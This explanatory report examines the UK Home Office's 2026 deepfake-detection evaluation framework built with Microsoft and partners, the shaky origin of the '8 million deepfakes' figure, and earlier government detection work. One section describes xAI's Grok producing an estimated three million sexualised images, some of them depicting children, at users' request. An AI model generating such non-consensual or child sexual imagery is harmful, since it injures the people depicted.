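# The UK government's work with Microsoft on deepfake detection

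## What did the UK government announce in February 2026?

On 5 February 2026 the Home Office, the UK ministry responsible for policing and crime, announced that it would work with Microsoft, other technology companies and academics on a way to test software that detects deepfakes. A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) to pass for a real record of a person or event. The Home Office called the project a "world-first deepfake detection evaluation framework".

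The UK government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* set out a two-step plan. The government and its partners would first test leading detection tools against "real world threats like sexual abuse, fraud and impersonation", so that ministers and police could learn where the tools fall short. Once testing was under way, the government would use it to "set clear expectations for industries on deepfake detection standards". The threats include fake sexual images, mostly of women and girls, and scams in which a criminal imitates the face or voice of a celebrity, politician, company boss or relative of the victim. The government estimated that people shared eight million deepfakes in 2025.

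Jess Phillips, then the junior Home Office minister for safeguarding and violence against women and girls, said the framework would "seek out the tactics of vile criminals, and close loopholes", and that it was time to "hold the technology industry to account". She added that criminals had made deepfakes of her too. Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, said the government was working with experts "to assess and detect harmful deepfakes". She called detection "only part of the solution" and said this was why the government had made it a crime to create intimate images of people without their consent and planned to ban nudification tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes.

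### A test of detectors

Many readers will have seen the announcement described differently. Reuters' *Britain to work with Microsoft to build deepfake detection system* (2026), whose text the Cyprus Mail also ran, began by describing Britain as developing "a system to spot deepfake material online". A week after the announcement, Global Government Forum's *UK government launches deepfake detection initiative as 'urgent national priority'* (2026) opened with a framework "to detect" harmful content. Anyone who read only these openings would think the government was building a tool with Microsoft to search the internet for deepfakes.

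The Home Office had not announced anything like that. As Reuters correctly reported in the third paragraph of its article, the government was working on an evaluation framework to set consistent standards for assessing deepfake detection tools.

A crash-test laboratory tests cars that manufacturers build. It drives each car into a concrete barrier at the same speed, measures the damage with sensors in dummies, and scores the results to show which car protected its dummies best. Opening the laboratory doesn't immediately make anyone safer. People become safer later if buyers choose the better cars, a regulator bars the worst ones from sale, or a manufacturer strengthens a car that scored badly.

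The UK's evaluation framework is a way to compare detectors, which are programs that estimate whether someone made or altered a media file with AI. It consists of a set of test files, a set of measures, and a procedure for running every detector in the same way so that the results are comparable. These results can give a police force or a bank that is choosing a detector an idea of how often each product is likely to be wrong. Someone with a suspicious video of their grandson asking for money would need to use a detector, because the framework doesn't assess individual videos for the public.

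The government seems to have planned to test existing deepfake detectors rather than build its own. In the trade press, Biometric Update's *New UK deepfake detection testing framework, challenge aim to meet crisis head-on* compared the plan to the work of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that tests other people's software for estimating age from a face or checking that a face on camera belongs to a live person. The Home Office also looked for existing detectors, rather than engineers to write one, for its January 2026 testing event. Its call, which techUK's *UK Home Office Deepfake Detection Challenge 2026* passed on to the trade body's members, asked anyone who already had "a tool that can identify deepfakes" to register.

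The Electoral Commission, the UK's independent regulator of elections, makes a useful contrast because it does look for deepfakes. It ran a pilot during the local elections of May 2026. According to Ball (2026), in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*, its AI went through about three million social media posts and flagged 147 items. Staff judged ten of these to be "really quite misleading" and referred them to the social media companies or the police. The eventual aim is to warn a candidate within three hours of a significant deepfake appearing. This is a detection system in the sense of the Reuters headline, since it takes in posts and produces warnings.

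The pilot also shows why somebody might want a framework. Ten serious cases out of 147 flags is about one in fifteen, which a handful of staff can manage. But those figures leave open how many misleading posts the AI passed over among the other three million, and nobody can find that out by running the system harder. It takes a set of files for which the right answer is already known, and building such sets is the business of an evaluation framework. (The two projects are easy to mix up for another reason. An Electoral Commission statement from April 2026 names as its partner in the pilot the Accelerated Capability Environment, the same Home Office unit that works on the framework.)

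Ministers, as well as headline writers, blurred the difference between testing detection software and detecting deepfakes. Phillips said the framework would seek out tactics and close loopholes, but testing software does neither. Kendall's phrase "assess and detect" combined the two activities. The line under the government's headline was more exact, stating that the framework would "identify gaps in deepfake detection".

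### Two words that shift their meaning

The UK government's definitions of a deepfake differ slightly. The Home Office's February announcement described deepfakes as fake images, video and audio "designed to deceive". *Deepfake detection technology* (2026), a research page from March by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), defines them as audio-visual content generated or manipulated with AI "to misrepresent someone or something". The difference matters most for sexual images. If a man uses a nudification tool on a classmate's photograph and shares the result in a group chat where everyone knows how he made it, he may deceive no one, but she is still harmed. DSIT's wording fits this case better than the Home Office's. Both definitions cover a genuine recording with one altered passage, and teams at the January event had to identify such "partially manipulated" media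 as well as outright fakes.

The Home Office used the word "standard" in two senses within a few paragraphs. A standard can be an agreed way of measuring something, as when every laboratory crashes cars into the same barrier at the same speed. It can also be a level that a product or company has to reach, such as a minimum crash-test score before a car goes on sale. The framework would establish "consistent standards for assessing" detection tools, which is the first sense, and would later produce expectations of industry on "deepfake detection standards", which sounds like the second. A government can compare thirty detectors in the same way without deciding how good a detector a social media company ought to run, or whether the company ought to run one at all.

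Over the following two weeks ministers and officials described the purpose in ways that pull apart along this line. Members of Parliament can put written questions to a department, and one such question asked how the Home Office would judge whether the framework had succeeded. In an answer of 17 February, Phillips (2026), in *Disinformation*, said that the purpose was to let government and law enforcement assess the "performance, robustness and operational value" of detectors. The criteria she listed were:

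- accuracy
- false positive and false negative rates (how often a detector calls a real file fake, and how often it lets a fake through)
- resilience to adversarial attacks, meaning deliberate attempts to fool the detector
- usability for investigators who have large volumes of material to get through

She said success would mean clear and comparable figures that support "evidence-based procurement decisions". On that account, the framework is there to help the police and other public bodies buy the right product. Her answer did not mention expectations of industry. Two days later, *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes*, a UK government case study published on 19 February, stated those expectations more firmly than before, saying that the test results "will set new standards for industry".

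The buying guide is better supported than the industry standard. It has named users and criteria, and it is the older idea. Phillips (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an answer to a different question five months before the announcement, said that earlier government work had already produced a tool for the "scientific evaluation of detection technologies", with figures to inform purchases. A guide is clearly needed. DSIT describes the market for detectors as "nascent", so a police force buying one has little to go on besides the sellers' claims. In February 2026 the industry standard had no named industry, no stated level of performance and no stated means of enforcement. Phillips had said in 2025 that the evaluation tool was under consideration "as a potential global standard", so the ambition to set a standard also predated the announcement, but the published documents show nothing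 beyond that ambition.

### The bodies involved

The February announcement named only one company and described the public bodies vaguely. The case study of 19 February named most of the organisations involved.

- The Home Office leads the project. It is the ministry for policing, crime and borders in the UK government.
- The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Kendall then headed, makes policy on AI and on online safety.
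- The Accelerated Capability Environment (ACE) is a Home Office unit that takes on technology problems from across the public sector and brings in outside firms and academics to work on them.
- The Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) covers broadcasting and the press among other things.
- HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) is the tax authority.
- The Alan Turing Institute is the UK's national institute for data science and AI.
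- Microsoft hosted the January event in London and is the one technology company that the government has named as a collaborator.

ACE is the least familiar of these and probably the closest to the practical work. It dates from 2017, and according to the Accelerated Capability Environment's *Annual Review 2025* (2025), it can call on 480 academics and around 400 organisations, three quarters of them small or medium-sized. It usually aims to deliver something within twelve weeks. ACE staff had looked into how to assess the accuracy of deepfake detectors before the framework had a name, and had drawn up a taxonomy of deepfakes so that departments would use the same terms. Private contractors run much of the unit's delivery. According to a post on its blog (sshah, *ACE*, 2026), PA Consulting and Plexal took over that role on 1 April 2026, within two months of the announcement.

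It is less clear why DCMS and HMRC are on the list, because the government has not described what either does in the project. HMRC may be involved because a tax authority has reason to worry about forged documents and callers who imitate someone else's voice. Fraudulent documents were among the problems set at the January event.

### What the Home Office left out

The announcement did not include a budget, a timetable, or the terms on which Microsoft or anyone else was taking part. It also did not name the "other world leading technology companies" or the detectors that would be tested. For its article *UK's 'world-first' deepfake detection framework unlikely to stop the fakes, says expert* (2026), the technology news site The Register asked the Home Office for a time frame and what technology was being used, but got no response. Microsoft referred the site to the Home Office's statement.

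Even the project's stage of development is unclear. On 5 February the government was "set to develop" the framework. On 17 February Phillips wrote that it "evaluates detection tools". On 19 February, according to the case study, the Home Office and its partners had already "launched" it, though results were still to come. Most likely, the 2025 evaluation tool was the core of the framework and the announcement gave a new name and a wider purpose to work in progress, though no official has said so outright.

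Few details have been published since. The parliamentary answers added the criteria, and the case study named the public bodies. In another answer on 17 February, Phillips ruled out publishing the framework itself, citing security. Asked whether the government would repeat its January event, Phillips said it would "continue to evaluate" detection capabilities, but gave no date. As of early December 2026, no budget, timetable, contract terms, or list of companies or tools has been made public.

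Two published sums cover a wider range of work than this project, so neither is its budget. *Police* (Hanson, 2026), a Home Office minister's answer to a House of Lords question in March, put spending on police AI since the 2024 election at £50 million. That figure covers "areas such as facial recognition, deepfake detection" and the automation of police control rooms, with no breakdown. The other sum is a £19.8 million contract, for which the Home Office (2026) published a notice on 6 February, the day after the announcement. It pays for ACE's private partner across all of the unit's work, for up to three years at first and up to five in total. In the 2024–25 financial year, 21 government bodies gave ACE work, on subjects including sonar, pet passports and the NHS App, so the total doesn't show how much the government is spending on deepfakes.

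## How common are deepfakes, and how sound is the figure of eight million?

Nobody knows how many deepfakes people share. The Home Office puts the number at 8 million in 2025, up from 500,000 in 2023. The 8 million figure appears to be a detection company's forecast from the spring of 2023, which someone later doubled four times. The government has published nothing to suggest that anyone counted deepfakes in 2025.

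### Where the number came from

The government stated the figure with more certainty each time it repeated it. The UK government's *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public*, a case study of earlier detection work by ACE, the Home Office's technology unit, gave "a projected eight million" for 2025. Biometric Update's *UK government declares deepfakes greatest challenge of the online age* covered the case study in February 2025, when the year had barely begun. In the UK government's announcement of 5 February 2026, the same eight million "are estimated to have been shared". Two weeks later, the UK government's follow-up case study stated that "around eight million deepfakes were shared". None of the three pages gives a source or a method for the figure.

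The figure of 500,000 is easier to trace. In *Deepfaking it*, a Reuters article from May 2023 about fake videos in the coming US presidential race, Ulmer and Tong (2023) reported an estimate by DeepMedia, a company that sells detection software, that people would share about 500,000 video and voice deepfakes on social media worldwide that year. So even the starting figure was a forecast, made with seven months of the year left, and it excluded still images. DeepMedia also told Reuters that three times as many video deepfakes and eight times as many voice deepfakes had appeared as in the same period of 2022, but the article doesn't explain how the company counted them. DeepMedia's founder testified to a US Senate subcommittee in April 2024. In *Written Testimony of Rijul Gupta*, Gupta (2024) described an "exponential increase" in deepfakes but gave no count.

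The likely route from 500,000 to 8 million appears in a sales document from another detection company. Proofly's *The Emerging Threat Landscape 2024 2025* starts from DeepMedia's figure and gives a projection of 8 million by 2025, "consistent with deepfakes doubling every six months". Two years contain four half-years, so the sum is:

500,000 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8,000,000

The calculation matches the 2025 figure exactly, which would be unlikely if somebody had measured that figure. This doesn't prove that the figure was calculated this way, since Proofly could have started with the 8 million and worked out a growth rate to fit it, and no official document confirms the calculation.

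The doubling rule is shaky. It seems to come from a count of deepfake videos in 2020, which the marketing agency Spiralytics repeats in a list of statistics. That count rose 73% in six months, from 49,081 to 85,047. If deepfakes had kept growing at that rate, DeepMedia's 500,000 would have become about 4.5 million by 2025. Spiralytics also lists a different count for 2023 of 95,820 videos, less than a fifth of DeepMedia's forecast, although DeepMedia also included voice recordings.

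Others have since misreported the growth rate. Going from 500,000 to 8 million means 16 times as many deepfakes, an increase of 1,500% over two years, or a fourfold rise each year. The computer scientist Siwei Lyu, writing in Fortune (2025), put annual growth at nearly 900% and credited the figures to DeepStrike, a cybersecurity firm. But Khalil (2025), in *Deepfake Statistics 2026*, the firm's regularly updated page, explains that DeepStrike had only been repeating the UK government's estimate. The European Parliament's *Children and deepfakes* also repeats the projection, and a news report in the Shepparton News attributed it to "government figures". A reader who saw the number in all these places could easily think that several organisations had counted deepfakes separately and agreed.

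### What eight million would mean if it were right

Even an accurate total would be a poor measure of harm. DeepMedia's comparison with 2022 covered video deepfakes "of all kinds", so a joke clip of a prime minister singing would presumably count the same as a fake sex video of a schoolteacher. Nobody has said whether the eight million deepfakes "shared" are separate files or posts, so one clip posted by a thousand accounts could count once or a thousand times. The figure is also not specific to Britain, since DeepMedia's forecast was for the whole world.

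A count of files also doesn't show how many people see them. In a poll reported in *Deepfake Defences*, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, found that 43% of people aged 16 and over, and half of children aged 8 to 15, believed they had come across a deepfake in the previous six months. People fooled by a deepfake would have answered no, and some who answered yes had probably mistaken something real for one.

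Colman, whose company Reality Defender sells deepfake detectors, writes in *1,500% Surge in Deepfakes* that the government's number is "small compared to our own observations". He doesn't say what those observations are, and his company gains if customers think the problem is bigger. He may still be right, because the forecast covers video and voice but leaves out still images, which caused the biggest deepfake scandal of the following winter.

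### Grok and the three million images

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into X, his social network. Newswav reports that on 29 December 2025 X gave users a feature for altering real photographs. People used it to undress those pictured or put them in bikinis and sexual poses. Musk joined in at first, reposting images of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis. X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical limits on undressing people on 14 January.

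The estimate of three million sexualised images comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January, and used AI to help sort them. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, were sexualised. The group applied that share to all 4.6 million to get 3,002,712, or about 190 a minute.

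The definition of a sexualised image affects the total far more than sampling error, which could move it by only about 30,000 in either direction because the sample was so large. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* explains that an image counted if it showed a person in a sexual position or in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or if it depicted bodily fluids. The total would therefore include an image made by a woman who asked Grok to edit her own photograph to show her in a bikini. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, CCDH cautioned that it had not looked at the original photographs or the users' requests, or established whether anyone had consented. Three million is therefore a fair estimate of sexualised images, but the number of non-consensual ones was probably smaller.

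The New York Times (2026) did its own analysis and conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. This figure is lower, but the two estimates conflict less than they seem to because the newspaper counted only women and covered nine days instead of eleven.

CCDH also estimated that 23,338 of the images showed children, one every 41 seconds. That number is much less certain than the three million. It implies about 100 such images in the sample, so chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. For one of the images, a user had Grok alter a girl's "before-school selfie" to show her in a bikini. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the post was still on X on 15 January, as were 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample.

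The number of sexualised images that one tool produced in eleven days was more than a third of the government's total for all deepfakes in a year. Some of these images would not meet the Home Office's definition of a deepfake, which requires an intent to deceive. But the definition does include images, so eight million is probably too low an estimate of all deepfakes worldwide in a year.

The scandal was also the immediate political background to the February announcement. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations. Liz Kendall made a statement to Parliament on 12 January, and UK Parliament's *Tackling non-consensual sexual deepfakes on social media* (2026) is the House of Lords version. Three days later a justice minister, Davies-Jones, told a committee of MPs that creating intimate deepfakes of adults without consent would be a crime from 6 February (*Commencement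 of offences relating to the creation of deepfake intimate images*, 2026). The framework announcement came the day before the new law took effect. It didn't mention Grok or X, and the government had been working on testing detectors for at least a year by then, so Grok can't be the reason the project exists, though it may well be why ministers chose to talk about it that week.

### Intimate images

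There is no official count of fake intimate images of adults in the UK. In December 2025 an MP asked how many reports of sexual deepfakes the police in England and Wales had recorded in each of the last three years. Jones (2026), in *Intimate Image Abuse*, answered for the Home Office that official statistics cover threats to share intimate photographs, but information on whether deepfakes were involved "is not centrally held". The government aims to halve violence against women and girls within a decade, but at the time of that answer it had no national figure for sexual deepfakes from which to measure progress.

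News reports offer a partial substitute. Resemble AI, a company that sells deepfake detection, identified 821 separate attacks in 1,760 reports from the first half of 2026. According to Khalil, 137 of these, about one in six, involved sexual images of adults or children without consent. Journalists mostly hear about cases with a famous victim, many victims or a criminal trial, so the true share could be very different. Resemble also linked 3.46 million files to the 821 attacks, and one tool produced much of that total. The tool was very likely Grok, in which case most of the total comes from CCDH's estimate.

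Surveys can reach victims who never go to the police or the press. The children's agency UNICEF, with the campaign network ECPAT and the police organisation INTERPOL, studied 11 countries and found that at least 1.2 million children had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. Global Issues' *Deepfake Abuse Is Abuse* (2026) puts the rate at about one child in 25, roughly one in every classroom. The 1.2 million total must be extrapolated from the answers of a much smaller group, and children may not know about a fake or may not want to tell an interviewer. But it clearly counts each child once, however many images of that child exist.

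### Child sexual abuse material

The best UK evidence concerns children, because people examine the images one by one. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK charity, find child sexual abuse material online, check it against the legal definition and work to have it removed. The IWF's figures for 2025 also show how much a growth rate depends on what is counted. Its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives the total for AI-made images and videos, while its *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) gives a figure for the videos alone. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* uses the number of reports, each of which can contain many images.

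| AI-made material counted by the IWF | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and videos together | about 7,000 | 8,029 | 14% |
| Videos only | 13 | 3,440 | 26,362% |
| Reports | 193 | 491 | 154% |

(The first two figures for 2024 follow from the published totals and percentages.)

Videos went from almost nothing to more than 40% of the material in one year, while the total rose by only 14%. The number of still images must therefore have fallen, from about 7,000 to about 4,600. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-made images in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025. The rise is real, but 2025 was a low year for still images, and the half-year total seems to be a little below the full-year total for 2024. At the pace of early 2026, the full-year total would still be far above those for 2024 and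 2025.

These are counts of what analysts found, so they also depend on where the analysts looked and how many were looking. They don't translate directly into numbers of victims either. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* warns that some children appear repeatedly and that some creators make large sets of images of the same child.

A second IWF series comes closer to counting British victims than any estimate of files shared worldwide, because it counts reports from people under 18 in the UK who have asked for help with sexual images of themselves. They use Report Remove, a service run with the helpline Childline, and since 2025 they have been able to indicate on the form that they think an image is fake. According to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026), 420 reports in the first half of 2026 included at least one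 suspected fake, compared with 397 in the whole of 2025. Analysts confirmed that the material in 268 of the 420 was illegal, up from 221 in all of 2025. The children themselves judge whether an image is fake, and the category includes ordinary photo editing. Some of the increase may also come from more children learning about the service.

### Fraud

The February announcement named fraud as a main threat but gave no figures for it, even in the statement from the City of London Police, the national lead force for fraud, that criminals were using AI to "scale harm at unprecedented speed".

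Most totals come from companies that add up publicly reported cases. Surfshark's *Deepfake fraud caused financial losses nearing $900 million* put worldwide losses at $410 million in the first half of 2025, more than the $359 million it found for all of 2024. Biometric Update's *‘Industrialized deception’ of deepfakes makes 2025 tipping point for detection market* gives Surfshark's later figure for the whole of 2025 as €860 million, or about $1 billion. Resemble AI's total for the same year was $1.28 billion. Neither figure can be complete, since over 80% of the incidents Resemble recorded had no disclosed loss. A few huge cases can also dominate such totals. Ofcom describes one in which a finance worker sent £20 million to fraudsters after a deepfake video call. The grandmother in Jess Phillips's example, deceived by a fake video of her grandchild, would probably never make the news and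 so wouldn't be counted.

Complaints to the police would include more of the small cases. The FBI began labelling complaints as AI-related in 2025 and logged over 22,000 that year, according to VoxBooster, a company blog. That label also covers scams that don't involve deepfakes, such as those using emails written by a chatbot.

Entrust, which checks customers' identities for banks and other firms, found deepfakes in one in five attempts to cheat its biometric checks, such as the selfie that a customer takes to open an account. This figure covers only one company and one kind of check, and it excludes attempts that succeeded unnoticed. People sometimes misread it as a fifth of all fraud, or even of all customers.

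### Elections

Researchers have found far fewer election deepfakes than the other figures might suggest. Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues, in *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, collected 231 deepfakes from social media between May and December 2024, around the US presidential election. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* examined 78 from that year's elections and concluded that political misinformation "is not an AI problem". Both studies collected known examples and did not estimate how many existed. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) sorts AI-made images by their apparent intent, with categories for defamation, propaganda and hate as well as for benign and non-political images, a distinction the figure of eight million does not make.

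PoliticsHome reports that a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that AI had affected the result of the UK's 2024 general election. The most recent British figure comes from the May 2026 pilot, during which Electoral Commission staff referred ten posts.

Counting individual fakes may also be the wrong way to measure this harm. Before the May elections, experts and politicians told PoliticsHome that they were less worried about a single viral deepfake than about a flood of synthetic content. PoliticsHome's article describes a group of channels that had put out more than 56,000 videos and drawn almost 1.2 billion views in 2025. A video in which an AI narrator reads out a false story may not imitate any real person, so it might never be counted as a deepfake, even if many voters watch it.

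## What had the UK built before the announcement?

By February 2026 the Home Office had been working on deepfake detection for about two years. It had run a public contest, and its technology unit, ACE, had helped test a government detector called EVITA. That work produced a set of test files and a repeatable way of using them. Much of what the government announced it would develop therefore seems to have existed already, although it has published too little to show exactly how much.

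### The Deepfake Detection Challenge of 2024

The contest was the idea of Andrew Tyeloo, who ran the Home Office's research programme on data science and AI. He took it to the Accelerated Capability Environment (ACE) towards the end of 2023, according to ACE's *Innovative solutions unveiled at the Deepfake Detection Challenge Showcase* (2024). DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute joined, and the organisers held two workshops in March 2024, one for government policy staff and one for specialists in the technology. ACE's *Unmasking deception* (2024), the public invitation, said the government wanted to know what existing tools could do and to gather evidence on where to invest in the 2024–25 financial year.

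More than 150 people attended a briefing in London on 1 May, where the organisers set five problems. The Accelerated Capability Environment's *Launching the Deepfake Detection Challenge* (2024) presents them only as questions, so the examples here are only illustrations.

- How can a tool find which parts of a file are fake? A fraudster might take a genuine video of a company boss and replace ten seconds of speech.
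- How can authenticity techniques confirm where a file came from? Some cameras attach signed information to a photograph when they take it.
- How can outside data help? If a video shows a minister speaking in Leeds on a day she spent in Brussels, her diary is better evidence than the pixels.
- How can tools help the people who have to make the judgement?
- How can "commonsense reasoning" help? A person would be suspicious of a street scene in which the shadows point in different directions.

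None of these questions is about how to measure whether a detector works. The Challenge was mainly a search for ideas, and some of the questions have little to do with software that takes in a file and returns a score. But the organisers had also promised in the invitation to "assess and evaluate" the tools, so testing was part of the plan from the start.

Teams then had eight weeks to develop their ideas on a purpose-built platform, with about two million files for training and testing. The files were probably a mix of real and synthetic, as the UK government's case study of ACE's detection work says. ACE's report of the showcase calls them a "synthetic database", which suggests that they were all fake, but then a program could have got a perfect score by labelling every file fake.

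The organisers received 17 submissions and picked six teams to present their work on 17 July at the Ministry of Sound, a London nightclub, to an audience of more than 200. Labour had inherited the project from the Conservatives after winning the general election less than two weeks earlier, and a DSIT minister eight days into the job visited several of the teams.

### What the teams made

The six were Frazer-Nash Consulting, IBM, Oxford Wave Research, OpenOrigins, Naimuri and a University of Southampton team called Safe and Sound. The organisers named them but did not describe their entries, so the details have to come from the teams, some of which have supplied more than others.

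*Taking on the Deepfake challenge in security and policing* (2025), by the engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash, gives the most detail. It describes two methods used together. One is an image classifier, a program trained to sort real images from fake ones, designed to show users the reasons for its answer. The other, which the firm calls Narrative Variance Analysis, compares what happens in a video with outside sources. If a clip shows the head of a bank announcing that the bank has run out of money, but no newspaper or stock exchange notice mentions this, the clip is probably fake, however realistic it looks. This method should suit disinformation about public figures. It would presumably help much less when a schoolgirl's classmate has made a fake nude of her, because there are no outside sources on what she did or didn't do.

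(Frazer-Nash also says that the organisers chose its work from "hundreds of ideas". The government's figure is 17 submissions, so the firm may be counting ideas that never got that far.)

Jennifer Williams, who researches speech and audio technology, led the Southampton entry. Her OECD speaker biography, *Jennifer Williams*, calls the entry "winning", but the organisers' accounts don't mention a winner. Naimuri, a software company owned by the defence firm QinetiQ, also took part. The company's own account, *Pioneering Deepfake Detection* (Wood, 2025), doesn't describe the tool.

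Four of the six (Frazer-Nash, Oxford Wave Research, Southampton and Naimuri) went on to user trials and benchmark tests, in which every tool runs on the same labelled files. The government described their work as a mix of existing products and early prototypes, aimed at areas including child sexual exploitation, disinformation and audio. It didn't explain why IBM and OpenOrigins were missing from the list.

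At least one entrant, PA Consulting, submitted a report instead of software. *Deepfakes* (June 2024) addressed the question about helping people to judge. It argued that tools will never give "a single definitive ruling" on whether a file is real, because techniques for making fakes advance as fast as techniques for catching them. It also distinguished two jobs that police want detectors to do. When officers scan a large collection for files worth a closer look, the detector should miss as few fakes as possible, and some false alarms are tolerable because a person will check. When an investigator has to decide whether a particular video is genuine, perhaps for a court, a false alarm could do serious damage.

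A detector that is good at scanning may be a poor choice for a courtroom, so a single ranking of detectors would mislead buyers. PA Consulting did not make the final six, but it may still have some influence on how detectors are compared, because it is one of the two firms that took over running much of ACE's work in April 2026.

### The trouble with the data

The organisers' lesson about data matters more for the later framework than any of the contest entries. They concluded that well-chosen data had been critical to progress and that a dataset "more representative of real-world operational scenarios would have been helpful".

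This is a polite admission that the collection's two million files did not sufficiently resemble the material officers actually see. Size was clearly not the problem. Police told ACE that officers can find up to a million child abuse images on one seized phone, so the whole collection was about as large as the contents of two such phones. A tool could therefore do well on the platform and still be of little use in an investigation, and nobody would know until an officer tried it.

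The gap is especially awkward for child abuse images. Possessing them is a crime, so a government can't simply hand real examples to every company that enters a contest. This may be partly why the next stage of the work took place closer to government, although the case study doesn't say so.

### EVITA and the "gold standard" dataset

EVITA, short for "evaluating video, text and audio", is itself a detector, so its name is confusing in this context. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), a government research body, and the Office of the Chief Scientific Adviser asked ACE to help develop it further.

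This time ACE put less emphasis on volume. It used what it had learned from the Challenge to build a reusable "gold standard" dataset for testing detection models, including those meant to find child sexual abuse material. "Gold standard" usually means that a dataset's labels are reliable enough to treat as the truth. Testers can run the same files again after developers change a detector to see whether it has improved.

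ACE says the work led to a "repeatable testing and evaluation approach", which also made a detector's results easier to interpret. The Home Office announced something very similar a year later. The case study, published by February 2025, doesn't give the dataset's size or contents, or how well EVITA scored.

Two companies, Naimuri and Bays Consulting, advised ACE when it tested EVITA with the new dataset. Naimuri was also one of the four teams whose tools were going into benchmark tests. If those tests used the same files and Naimuri had seen them, it would have had an advantage over the other three teams. There is no evidence that this happened, and ACE may well have kept the two jobs apart, but a testing body that wants buyers to trust its results would normally explain how it did so, and the government has not given enough explanation.

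The police have published a fuller description of the method. Science & Technology in Policing's *Insights from the Generative AI Academic Advisory Group* (2025) summarises a January 2025 meeting at which a Dstl researcher presented a procedure for testing detectors of AI-generated child abuse images and of deepfake audio more generally. Dstl had tried the procedure on its own image and audio detectors. The summary doesn't name EVITA, but the laboratory, subject and timing match, so it very probably describes the same work or something closely related.

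The procedure scored three things:

- overall performance
- fairness and bias, meaning whether the detector works equally well for different groups of people
- computational efficiency, or how much computing the detector needs

Bias in a detector could cause harm. If a detector had learned mostly from southern English voices, it might label genuine recordings of Glaswegians as fake more often, and a Glaswegian witness would then find it harder to get the police to believe a recording. Efficiency also matters, because at one second per image, checking a phone holding a million images would take eleven and a half days.

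At the same meeting, Home Office staff said they had finished their report on the 2024 Challenge and would turn to its recommendations in the next financial year. They also described a plan for a "benchmarking capability" that would compare detectors and pick out promising foreign ones for trials in the UK. So the Home Office had intended to build something like the framework for at least a year before ministers announced it.

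The Accelerated Capability Environment (ACE) also produced a taxonomy that sorts deepfakes by type, attributes and use. According to its annual review, staff read more than 30 papers and talked to experts to develop it. Testers need categories like these to report anything more helpful than an overall score. A bank worried about cloned voices on the telephone, for example, gains little from learning that a product is right 90% of the time on everything from celebrity videos to forged passports.

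### How much of the framework was new?

In September 2025 an MP asked the Home Office how effective AI detection was at preventing online child sexual abuse. Phillips, the minister who later launched the framework, replied by describing the 2024 Challenge, but gave no measure of effectiveness. She said a "key outcome" had been the tool for scientifically evaluating detectors, which the government was considering as a potential global standard, and that the next phase would "identify and benchmark" more products. She repeated this almost word for word on 5 November, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Intimate Image Abuse and Offences against Children* (2025).

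It isn't certain what this tool was. Phillips credited it to the Challenge, whereas ACE's case study traces its repeatable method to the EVITA work. The two accounts are fairly easy to reconcile, since ACE applied its experience from the Challenge to EVITA, and a minister may well have combined the two projects in a short answer. The tool could also be software built around the method later in 2025. No published document connects the tool to the method.

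The stated purpose hardly changed between September and February. According to the earlier answer, the tool offered "actionable metrics to support informed procurement decisions". On 17 February 2026, Phillips again promised figures to support "evidence‑based procurement decisions". Both statements seem to describe the same tool.

DSIT's ministers don't seem to have treated the framework as a separate project either. Two days before the announcement, Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister there, told an MP that the government was running the Deepfake Detection Challenge 2026, which he called "a programme". His answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2026), doesn't mention a framework. On 5 June, four months after the announcement, a DSIT answer on AI-made disinformation mentioned the Challenge and a forthcoming taskforce on labelling AI content, but not the framework.

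Still, some of what the Home Office announced in February looks new, including the wider range of threats. Dstl's procedure covered abuse images and audio, while the framework is supposed to cover "all types of detection tools" and to include fraud, impersonation and sexual images of adults. The wider range adds work, because each new threat needs its own test files, and the Challenge had already shown that finding suitable files is the hard part. The government could therefore fairly say that it was still "set to develop" a method for all kinds of media, even if it already had a sound one for two of them.

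The criteria also changed, at least on paper. Phillips's list for the framework includes resistance to deliberate attempts to fool a detector, which is not in the summary of Dstl's procedure. Her list leaves out fairness and bias, which the government's own scientists at Dstl thought worth measuring. She introduced the list with "including", so the framework may still test for bias, but it would be a pity if the government had dropped the measure.

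Before the announcement, the Home Office had a working method for comparing products, a set of test files and a plan. The announcement's biggest addition is the promise to set expectations for industry, which is in neither of the 2025 answers.

### The live event of January 2026

The second Challenge was for finished tools, while the first had been mainly for ideas. techUK's *Join the Deepfake Detection Challenge 2026!* (2025) called for entries on 28 October and asked for "accuracy, speed, and reliability". Biometric Update's *UK tackles threat of generative AI with new Deepfake Detection Challenge* describes two parts, benchmark testing and a live event built around realistic scenarios.

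The live event ran for four days at Microsoft's offices in London. *Deepfakes at industrial scale*, by the News Media Coalition, a press industry group that sent observers, dates the event to February. But on 5 February the UK government said it had taken place "last week", which puts it in late January.

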